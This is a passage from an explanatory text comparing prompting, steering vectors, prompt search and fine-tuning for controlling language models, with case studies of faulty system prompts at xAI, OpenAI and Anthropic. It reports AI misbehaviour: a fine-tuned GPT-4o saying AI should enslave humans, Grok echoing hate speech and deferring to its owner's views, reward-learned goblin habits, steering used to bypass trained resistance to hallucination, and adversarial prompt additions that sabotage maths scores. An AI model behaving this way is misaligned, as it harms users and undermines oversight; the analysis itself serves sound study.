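Some concepts determine the text more exactly than others. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested targets at three levels of detail. A general target might be to sound enthusiastic, a more specific one to use celebratory emphasis, and the most exact one to include the word "hooray". They wrote eight targets for each level in each of three areas (personality, sentiment and style) and tested Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. An LLM judge scored the same three qualities as in AxBench, but from 0 to 4.

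The table shows their results averaged over the three models and three areas. RePS is a steering vector trained on pairs of good and bad answers rather than computed from averages.

| Method | General trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three pairs of examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference of means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
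| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

For general traits, steering did about as well as a plain prompt and expressed some traits more strongly. On Gemma's personality targets, steering with the difference of means scored 3.16 for expressing the trait, against 2.57 for the plain prompt, but lost most of that lead because its outputs were less relevant and fluent. Adding three pairs of examples to the prompt put prompting ahead of steering on Qwen and Llama and level with it on Gemma, although the steering vectors were derived from 70 pairs.

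When the task required exact wording, the simple vector was hardly better than no control. Raising its strength made the answers worse without making the required word appear. A vector for enthusiasm makes many cheerful words slightly more likely, but to produce "hooray" once, the model has to make that word very likely at one point in the text and then unlikely again.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found a different boundary. Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, from double spacing to impersonating Albert Einstein, and an LLM judge scored the results from 0 to 100. They also planned to test fine-tuning, but report results only for prompting and steering. On personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. Prompting scored higher on public figures, with 89.1 against 51.4 for steering, and on stock characters such as pirates, with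 88.7 against 67.1.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge. Llama presumably knows a good deal about Marie Curie, since it impersonates her convincingly when a prompt names her. The model can use the name to recall specific facts as it generates each later token, while the vector, an average over a hundred or so answers, may keep little more than a tone of voice.

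Steering was more effective than prompting at producing some behaviours that developers try to prevent. For hallucination, in which a model makes things up, steering scored over 60 points higher. Training discourages hallucination, so a model probably resists prompts to hallucinate, and adding a vector halfway through the network bypasses some of that resistance. Steering is therefore useful to researchers studying these faults and to attackers who have the model's weights.

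The average relevance score was about 80 under prompting and 44.0 under steering, and average coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. These averages include trials at high steering strengths, where quality dropped steeply, so a carefully chosen strength would do less harm. Bas and Novak steered at only one layer, and other layers might suit other behaviours. They also found no easy way to predict what would work. The distance between the positive and negative examples was practically uncorrelated with success (*r* = −0.045).

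### Prompts push on some tokens and leave others alone

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) looked at why a prompt works better than a steering vector. They had a model write an answer under a prompt that asked for sycophancy, then ran the model over the same answer without that prompt and compared the activations. The difference, which shows the prompt's effect at each token, was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. The pattern was similar for other traits and models. This agrees with the proof by Dherin and colleagues that a prompt amounts to a different weight change at every token. Most steering methods, by contrast, add the same vector at every token.

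Their own method adjusts the push to the token:

**h**′ = **h** + α max(0, **w** · **h** + *b*) **z**

The direction **z** is the same for every token. The vector **w** and the number *b* determine how much of it each token gets, and a token gets none if **w** · **h** + *b* is negative. Training adjusts all three to reproduce the activations that the prompt caused. The most successful version, A-PSR, does this at every layer.

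A-PSR beat prompting on AxBench, scoring 0.871 against 0.731 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger Gemma model. When the researchers compared equally coherent answers, A-PSR was also better at giving models an undesirable personality, by about one point out of 100 on two Llama models and 12 points on Qwen.

Training the vector to imitate the prompt may matter more here than adjusting its strength for each token. On the larger Gemma, a constant vector at one layer scored 0.322 when it was computed from a difference of means and 0.903 when it was trained to imitate the prompt. The version with a separate strength for each token scored 0.900. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers partly correct the effect of applying the vector at the wrong tokens.

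The method also depends on prompting, because it learns from activations that a prompt produced. In the personality tests, the researchers first removed the answers in which the prompt had failed, so A-PSR learned only from successful ones. A developer therefore needs a prompt that works at least some of the time before using the method.

Prompting still outperformed steering on some formatting instructions, scoring 85.7% on Gemma 2 9B against 71.9% for the best steering method. Some of these instructions contain a number, such as "Include two sections", and a single vector for "sections" can't encode the number. Combining prompting and steering worked best, scoring 93.1% on the same model. On Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, using a steering vector alongside the prompt raised accuracy from 72.5% to 89.8% but slightly lowered coherence.

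In Llama 3.2 3B, replacing a prompt with A-PSR's learned vectors, which imitate that prompt, changed the model's activations less than switching to another prompt that asked for the same trait. This was true from the tenth layer on.

### What steering breaks

A score for fluency and relevance misses other kinds of harm. For example, a model altered to mention baseball may also become worse at arithmetic. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) measured 11 side effects of 23 methods on the two Gemma 2 models. Besides relevance and fluency, the tests covered knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, truthfulness, social bias, compliance with precise instructions, and how often the model gave in to harmful requests or refused harmless ones.

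No steering method expressed the target concepts more strongly than a good prompt without also causing more side effects. A-PSR, which had beaten prompting in May, raised the concept score by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, but the 11 measures worsened by an average of 11% and 12% of their full range, respectively. Stronger steering generally caused more side effects. At low strengths, a few methods slightly improved some abilities, and reversing the vector undid the improvement, so concepts seem to overlap inside the model.

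Yang and colleagues also tested English-trained changes on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows results for the smaller Gemma model. The first three columns of numbers are points out of 2 for English requests, and the last is the share of the overall improvement that carried over to the other languages.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
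|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Like steering, LoRA and full fine-tuning express concepts more strongly than prompting does but make answers less relevant, though the figures for full fine-tuning come from only 13 concepts. Anyone who needs the strongest possible effect and can accept less relevant answers may therefore want access to the model's internals. For most of what companies ask of an assistant, prompting is the better choice because its effect is only slightly weaker and its answers have fewer faults.

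All of these trials used models with at most nine billion parameters, most of them released in 2024. Newer models follow prompts better, which should favour prompting further, but only the leading companies can run the same comparison on their own models.

### Searching for a prompt or training by reward

Developers more often want a model to answer correctly than to mention baseball, and they have a set of questions to test it on. Reinforcement learning uses these questions to change the model's weights. The model attempts each question several times, a grader scores the attempts, and software makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

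In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of questions to change the prompt. Their program runs the current prompt on a few questions and gives a language model the full record, including the reasoning, the scores and any error messages. The model identifies what went wrong and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on those questions, the program tests it more widely and keeps it. A search that always continues from the best prompt so far tends to get stuck, so GEPA also continues from prompts that are best on at least one question, even if their average score is lower.

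The researchers compared GEPA with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, on the open-weight model Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 attempts for each task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051.

| Task | Original prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
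| Delegating without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.8 |

Differences between the prompts explain much of the largest gain. For the questions that need several documents, the original prompt for the second search read, "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." It didn't say that the search should look for what the first one had missed. GEPA's version explained this at length, with examples. Under reinforcement learning, the model kept the original prompt and had to learn this from scores alone. GEPA was therefore partly repairing an underspecified instruction, and a careful person could have written some of the repair at the start.

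Reinforcement learning did clearly better only on AIME, which has just 30 problems. But one would expect it to do better there, because no short text explains how to solve competition problems to a model that can't yet solve them.

Prompt search also works on closed models, because it needs only their input and output text. GEPA raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts it had developed for Qwen, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score to 62.0, so much of what they contained was information about the tasks rather than tricks specific to Qwen.

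The same program can search for bad prompts. Agrawal and colleagues had it look for harmless-looking additions that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME without contradicting the task. It added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most answers ended with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of the number. GPT-5 Mini could evidently still do the mathematics, but the odd remarks had changed how it interpreted the formatting instruction.

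### Later tests of prompt search

Some of the gains from prompt search come from format too. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt told the model to give only the final answer in a box and to write exact values instead of decimals, so answers that had nearly matched the expected ones now matched exactly. This helps software that reads the answers, but it didn't necessarily make the model better at mathematics.

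A prompt search can also overfit its sample, as the theory of hard prompts predicts. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA optimized the prompt for an agent on *Terminal-Bench*, which tests agents on command-line tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after one set of tasks and 195 after another. The additions were lessons from individual tasks, some with details that applied nowhere else, and they made the agent worse at tasks it hadn't seen.

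Agrawal also co-wrote the most thorough later comparison, which is less favourable to prompts. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) write that prompt search alone usually can't match training the weights. They alternated the two, with a round of GEPA before every few steps of reinforcement learning, and compared this with reinforcement learning alone on three tasks. Reinforcement learning alone took 1.4 to 3 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy. They estimate that the combination's accuracy would also level off higher, at 47.4% instead of 43.0% for predicting the output of code, 49.2% instead of 46.4% for mathematics, and 25.0% instead of 17.3% for a hard version of the claim-checking task.

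They then tested the trained weights and the new prompt separately. On claim checking, the trained weights with the original prompt scored 11.6%, the original weights with the new prompt 10.6%, and the two together 21.2%. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 47.2%, and nearly all of the gain came from the weights. The mathematics model was unusually bad at following instructions, which may have limited the prompt's effect, but the result fits the earlier one on AIME. Training is useful for improving skills that the developer can't put into words, since a prompt can supply only what the developer or a program can write down.

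Prompt changes and reinforcement learning can help each other, as in a small puzzle where the model had to find a path between two points in a network. The model almost never succeeded at first, so reinforcement learning alone had no successful attempts to reinforce and made no progress for about 250 steps. With GEPA added, progress began after about 50 steps. GEPA put feedback about where a path had gone wrong into the prompt, and the model then had a few successes for the training to reinforce.

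Training the weights alone also interfered with later learning. After a model had learned mathematics by reinforcement learning, the researchers trained it on claim checking. Its accuracy fell to almost zero within 40 steps and stayed there for the remaining 360. A model that had learned mathematics by the combined method learned claim checking about as well as one that had not first been trained on mathematics. Its weights had needed to change less because the prompt contained part of what it had learned.

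### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

A developer with documents or examples can paste them into the prompt or fine-tune the model on them. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues compared the two methods on the same data. They invented facts, partly with nonsense words so that the facts couldn't have been in the model's training data, and asked questions that required a small inference. For example, if a text states that femps are more dangerous than glons, it follows that glons are less dangerous than femps.

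Models generally made inferences from facts, such as reversing them, more reliably when the facts were in the prompt than when the models had been fine-tuned on them. Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce the training sentences in their original order, so it may fail when a question starts from the other end. When the text is in the prompt, attention can link the words in either direction. However, fine-tuned models could sometimes reverse a fact that belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. Fine-tuning also worked better when the researchers first had a model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt and then added those inferences to the training data.

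New knowledge therefore usually belongs in the prompt, as long as it fits. Prompts also need very little data. Xu and colleagues found that a handful of examples gave most of the benefit for general traits, and that more examples could hurt when the target was an exact wording. Among the internal methods, Yang and colleagues found that a difference of means achieves much of its modest effect with six examples, whereas LoRA needs far more to reach its best. Training the weights becomes the stronger choice when the goal is to teach a skill through practice and thousands of graded examples are available.

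Weight changes have an advantage in long conversations. A system prompt stays the same length as the conversation grows, so its share of the model's attention tends to shrink. In 2024 Kenneth Li and colleagues had pairs of chatbots talk to each other and found that Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 drifted from their system prompts within eight rounds. Newer models probably follow their prompts for longer. A change to the weights affects every token, however long the conversation, although behaviour learned from single exchanges may not carry over to later turns.

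Cost depends on how often people use the system. At one dollar per million input tokens, a 1,000-token prompt adds $1,000 to the cost of every million requests, or less if the provider discounts repeated text. Fine-tuning can move those instructions into the weights for a one-time cost, but that cost recurs whenever the rules or the underlying model change. A longer prompt can also save money by shortening the answers. In the DeepSeek test, GEPA's prompt cut the average output from 1,104 tokens to 727 and the waiting time by 30%.

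### Narrow training with wide effects

A prompt's side effects end with the conversation, but fine-tuning can have lasting side effects on tasks unrelated to the training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about a fifth of its answers were harmful or hostile, and some said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no such answers.

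The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The code was the same, so the difference apparently came from the kind of assistant that would write it without being asked. The examples were underspecified, as instructions can be. All 6,000 fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user", and the model learned something broader than the first description. Companies also encounter milder surprises from training, such as some deployed models' habit of mentioning goblins.

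A developer can test a fine-tuned model before release, but only for faults that somebody thinks of. An instruction in a prompt at least remains readable, and a user can delete it.

### Training targets are often written in English too

Most of the internal changes in these trials began as English sentences, so they can inherit the ambiguity of language even though gradients and vectors are numbers. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples from a short description of each concept. Bas and Novak made their vectors with five prompts for each trait and five for its opposite. An LLM judge, with its own instructions, then decided which strength was best. Jørgensen and Hansen found that AxBench's judge had given some answers no points for the concept even though they were on exactly the right topic. If a developer uses such scores to pick a strength, the judge's misreadings affect the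 result.

Some training targets do not depend on a written description. A mathematics grader can compare two numbers, and a test suite can run a program. People can also choose the better of two letters of condolence without being able to say why, and a model can learn from thousands of such choices something that no instruction contains. But companies also train on written principles. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are long published documents about how each company's models should behave, and both companies use them in training.

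In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues tested how well such documents determine behaviour. They used software to generate more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values. For instance, a business owner might ask how to charge more in rich districts than in poor ones, which sets the owner's profit against fairness to customers. Twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded, and in more than 70,000 cases their answers differed significantly in the values they favoured.

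Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because companies want different things. Comparing OpenAI's models with one another is more telling, because they share a published spec. In cases where these models disagreed strongly, frequent violations of the spec were 5 to 13 times as common as in other cases. The researchers read such cases and found principles that contradicted each other or were too vague to favour any answer. The language models they used to judge compliance also disagreed about what the spec required.

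The study doesn't prove that the wording caused the disagreements. A hard dilemma could lead models to disagree and to violate even a very clear text, and the models also differ in age and size. But a vague principle doesn't specify which behavior to train, so that behavior has to come from the examples, the graders or what the model learned earlier.

The shop could have the same trouble with its refund rule if it fine-tuned a model on 5,000 customer messages and used a judge to grade each reply by the sentence "Refund customers who return an item within 30 days." The model would probably treat the thirtieth day more consistently than it did with a prompt. But the judge's grades would have determined whether that day counts, and neither the shop nor its customers could read that decision in the model's millions of weights.

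## What happened when companies steered deployed models by prompt

Companies that hold a model's weights often edit its system prompt instead of retraining it. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cites the programmer Lucas Hansen's explanation that a new prompt can change behaviour quickly, without a full update of the model. But a badly chosen sentence in the prompt can also affect every user at once. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published an explanation of a fault that a system prompt either caused or was used to suppress.

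### An unauthorised edit to Grok

Grok is xAI's chatbot, and xAI is Elon Musk's AI company. Anyone on the social network X can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply, so outsiders often notice changes in its behaviour within hours.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included the instruction "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, publicly confirmed this and blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. xAI removed the line. In April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects fine-tuning or some other hidden control (*xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025). Grok also draws on posts and web pages, so a change in what it found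 there could have contributed.

At about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt again. For a few hours, Grok answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the unfounded claim that white farmers there are being murdered in an organised campaign. It replied this way to a question about a baseball pitcher's pay and to a picture of a dog. When users objected, Grok often apologised and then returned to the subject.

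xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The company already had a review process for prompt changes, and somebody had got round it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised stricter checks, a team to monitor Grok day and night, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It did not name the employee or publish the offending text.

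Grok itself produced a possible version of that text. Futurism reports that the Princeton professor Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to recite its "verbatim" instructions. The recited instructions required it to accept the genocide claim as real and to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated". Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warns against trusting the recital, because chatbots make things up. By then Grok was also citing users' posts and news reports about the tampering, and could have assembled a plausible instruction from them.

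The exact wording matters for judging how well the prompt worked. If Tufekci's version is right, the model followed its instructions when it brought South Africa into a conversation about baseball. If the real instruction covered only questions about South Africa, the model applied it far too widely. Even if Tufekci's version is right, the prompt controlled the model's choice of subject better than the opinion it expressed. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes the reply to the baseball question, which called the genocide claim "highly debated" and mentioned a South African ruling that had dismissed it as imagined.

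On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, calling the figure of six million a claim of "mainstream sources". The Decoder suggests this was a side effect of an instruction to distrust mainstream accounts. This is plausible because such an instruction doesn't specify which accounts to distrust, but xAI has not confirmed it.

### Sixteen hours in July

The second incident involved several changes within a few days. The table gives times in the Pacific zone, where xAI reported them.

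| Date in 2025 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that Grok has improved "significantly" | Public post |
| 6 July | News site reports an antisemitic reply about Hollywood | Public post |
| 6 or 7 July | xAI tells Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims | Published prompt |
| 7 July, about 11 pm | A software update adds old instructions to the prompt | xAI's statement |
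| 8 July | Grok praises Hitler and calls itself "MechaHitler" | Public posts |
| 8 July | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line | Published prompt |
| 8 July, about 3:13 pm | xAI switches off Grok's replies on X | xAI's statement |
| 9 July | xAI releases a new model, Grok 4 | Public announcement |
| 11 and 12 July | xAI apologises and explains | xAI's statement |

At first, reporters connected the posts with the published edit. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, as saying that the changes appeared to have encouraged toxic replies. xAI later said the cause was instead an update to other software, which had added eleven obsolete instructions to the prompt that remained in use for 16 hours.

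xAI tested the instructions by removing some of them and observing the result, a procedure called ablation. It blamed three, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response". The third was "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

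None of these sentences mentions Jews or Hitler, and the last two might appear in any company's social media guide. But "reflect" can mean either taking a post's tone into account or copying it. According to xAI, Grok went along with whatever others had written earlier in a thread, including hate speech, because it prioritized these instructions over its core values. The old line about causing offence also lacked the published one's condition that politically incorrect claims be well substantiated.

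Outsiders could read the posts and the published prompt, but they had to rely on xAI's account of the update and the ablations, which gives no figures for how often each line led to a bad reply. The update also can't explain the reply about Hollywood, in which Grok repeated an old trope about Jewish executives, because The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* dates the report of that reply to Sunday 6 July, the day before the update. The published edit, the improvement Musk had announced on Friday, or the model's ordinary behaviour could have produced that reply.

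xAI's statement blamed the software around the model and not the model itself. On 12 July, however, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt without solving the problem, because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative (2025) reproduces the post. The two explanations are compatible. The instructions set off the behaviour, but Grok could imitate antisemitic slogans only because it had learned them in training.

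### Forty-one questions under successive prompts

The New York Times tested the effect of Grok's prompts separately from the events around them. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They did this through Grok's programming interface, using system prompts from different dates that xAI had deployed, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

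One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to choose. In June, after Grok told a user on X that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, Musk complained that it was "parroting legacy media" and promised a correction. With the 6 July prompt, which invited politically incorrect answers, Grok associated the left with more violent incidents.

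By 11 July, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (FlowingData, 2025, citing the Times). The prompts asked for politically incorrect claims and distrust of the media, but apparently did not specify a position on tax or abortion. The model had to apply these general instructions to each question, and its answers on social issues often went against what Musk seemed to want.

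The totals alone are weak evidence of a push to the right. If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 31% of the time. The grouping by subject is harder to explain as chance, and so is the difference from a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions. That version's answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

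Prompt edits could also reverse the political slant of Grok's answers within days. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts moved the answers sharply to the left, and that xAI undid this a few days later. Grok's answer to how many genders there are changed from "potentially infinite" on 8 July to two by 11 July.

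The reporters could choose the prompt, but xAI controlled the model behind the interface. If xAI changed the model between two rounds of questions, that change would explain some of the difference in the answers. The test also compared whole prompts, so it could not isolate the effect of a single phrase.

Outsiders learn much less about why a model's behaviour changed when they don't have the old prompts. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares how two releases of Grok answered questions about abortion from simulated users with different political identities. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the opening question and the first follow-up, while Grok 4.3 was more likely to answer conservatives. The audit could show that the behaviour had changed, but not whether xAI had intended the change or caused it by accident in training.

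Researchers can sometimes detect an edit to a prompt from the model's answers alone. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tested such a method on the published prompt for Grok 4 and a copy rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest that the method works on long commercial prompts as well as short artificial ones. But the test used a single rewrite with a strong slant, and a company could make a much subtler one.

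### Prompts as a temporary repair

xAI also used the prompt to correct faults that it attributed to the model. Soon after the release of Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. When they asked for its surname, which it doesn't have, it searched the web, found the jokes about the July incident and answered "MechaHitler". xAI added an instruction that answers must come from "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison (2025) links to the edit in the public record. The company promised a correction to the model as well, according to The Decoder (2025).

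OpenAI's trouble with models that kept mentioning goblins shows more clearly how the two kinds of repair differ. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the fault through several models. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was too familiar in conversation, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few odd mentions of creatures in ChatGPT's replies asked colleagues to count them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words were still rare, so nobody was very worried.

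With GPT-5.4 the habit became much more noticeable, and OpenAI found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT then offered users a choice of personalities, each with its own system prompt. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The prompt for this personality asked for "playful use of language" and said that the strangeness of the world should be "acknowledged, analyzed, and enjoyed". The passages OpenAI published from it do not mention goblins. The creature words came from reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI had rewarded answers in a nerdy style. The reward turned out to favour answers that mentioned creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same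 problems without those words.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it, though from a much lower starting point. The reward changed weights that the model uses in every conversation, so the prompt could not confine the effect to one personality.

Later training probably reinforced the habit. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as fine-tuning examples, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. A search also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

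OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees who tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, immediately noticed its references to goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to the agent's prompt.

Outsiders found that instruction in Codex's published code before OpenAI had explained it. It began "Never talk about goblins" and also banned gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and any other creature, unless one was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* notes that the sentence appeared twice in the prompt.

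The ban could be applied to a finished model immediately, whereas the changes to the reward and the data could help only in later training. But the ban applied only in products that included it. Gizmodo describes a Google employee's chat logs from agents that ran GPT-5.5 in a different program, OpenClaw. One agent had used "goblin" several times in a day, apparently to mean "thingy". An OpenAI employee confirmed that such behavior was one reason for the ban.

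The ban is also easy to remove. OpenAI published a command that deletes every line containing the word "goblins" from the instructions and then starts Codex. Any user can compare the agent's answers with and without the ban, but OpenAI's account includes neither such a comparison nor figures for a model trained entirely after the fix. The reason to expect the training fix to last is that it removes the known cause of the habit, while the prompt leaves the habit in the weights and instructs the model not to show it.

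### A limit of 25 words

In April 2026, a reasonable-looking instruction made Anthropic's Claude Code perform worse, although the underlying model was sound. Users had been complaining since early March that its work had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | In effect in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
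| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| A bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| A system prompt line about brevity | 16 to 20 April | Worse coding |

The third change came with a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote at greater length than its predecessor. The new line was an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words. A tool call is an action by the agent, such as opening a file or running a test. Only the limit on final responses had an exception, which was for tasks that needed more detail.

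Anthropic tested the line for several weeks before release and found no decline. During the later investigation, it removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran broader tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic withdrew the line immediately. It says the line did harm in combination with other prompt changes.

An instruction to write less can limit a model's reasoning as well as change its style, because the model builds on its own earlier text. Anthropic notes that writing at length makes Opus 4.7 better at hard problems, but does not say whether this is why the line made the model perform worse.

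A drop of this size is easy to miss. Suppose an agent solves 70% of a set of tasks with one prompt and 67% with another. If each prompt gets its own random sample, the difference is twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) only when each sample has about 1,900 tasks:

0.03 = 2 × √((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / *n*),  so  *n* ≈ 1,900

Running both prompts on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, but a test of a hundred would still often show no difference. Users had even less chance of identifying the line, because it arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7 and nobody outside Anthropic had used that model in Claude Code without it.

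The fault affected only the products that used the prompt. Anthropic reports that customers who used the models through its API, with their own prompts, were not affected. OpenAI's goblin problem, by contrast, also appeared in other companies' software that used the model.

Users disputed parts of Anthropic's account. InfoQ (2026) reports that one user found the brevity instructions still in the prompt after the company had announced their removal. This contradicts Anthropic unless the user had an older version or had found different lines. Others complained that Claude Code passed work to a cheaper model, Haiku, more often than they expected. Anthropic's explanation doesn't mention these handoffs, which users could see only in detailed logs.

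### Finding the responsible line

xAI and Anthropic could inspect every weight of their models, yet both looked for the faulty instruction by deleting lines and running the model again. This is cheap and needs no theory of how the model works, but the result can mislead when lines interact.

If either of two lines is enough to make a chatbot abusive, deleting only one changes nothing, so someone who removes one line at a time will conclude that both are harmless. If the abuse occurs only when both lines are present, deleting either one stops it, and each looks like the sole cause. Removing xAI's eleven restored instructions one at a time requires testing 12 versions of the prompt, including the complete one. Testing every combination requires 2¹¹, or 2,048, versions, and each version needs many runs.

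### What incident reports can show

The laboratory trials tested prompts on fixed questions, while these incidents add evidence from real use, where customers argue with a chatbot, provoke it and reply to one another. A few sentences in Grok's prompt were apparently enough to help turn it into a source of Nazi slogans overnight. But people share the most shocking posts, and xAI has not published what share of Grok's replies on 8 July were antisemitic. OpenAI's goblin figures are more useful for judging how common a behavior was because they compare the number of mentions with the number of responses.

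The reports also show that the speed of a repair depends heavily on someone noticing the fault. xAI stopped obviously offensive posts within hours. Anthropic took four days to withdraw a line whose effect appeared in one of its tests. OpenAI found the reward behind the goblins months after it first counted them, when the next model was already in training.

The reports can't show how often prompt edits fail. Companies edit prompts often, and the news rarely covers edits that work as planned or those that make answers slightly worse without anyone noticing. Three or four famous failures could come from ten edits or from ten thousand. When several changes overlap, as they did in July 2025, it may not even be possible to tell from a report which edit failed.

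The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that xAI publishes its prompts but little about its training data or how it shapes the model's behaviour. A reader can count the edits in a public record of prompts, but needs the same model to measure what each one did. Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, separately for each model. If it keeps the results, it can calculate how often its edits go wrong, but outsiders will know the rate only if Anthropic publishes the results.

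## What customers of closed models can change, and how they cope

xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic could repair their faults in the prompt or in training because they hold the weights. Customers have only the controls that a developer's programming interface offers, and the developer can withdraw them. During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both withdrew controls that reach deeper than a prompt, and mostly recommended written instructions instead.

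### Controls that came and went

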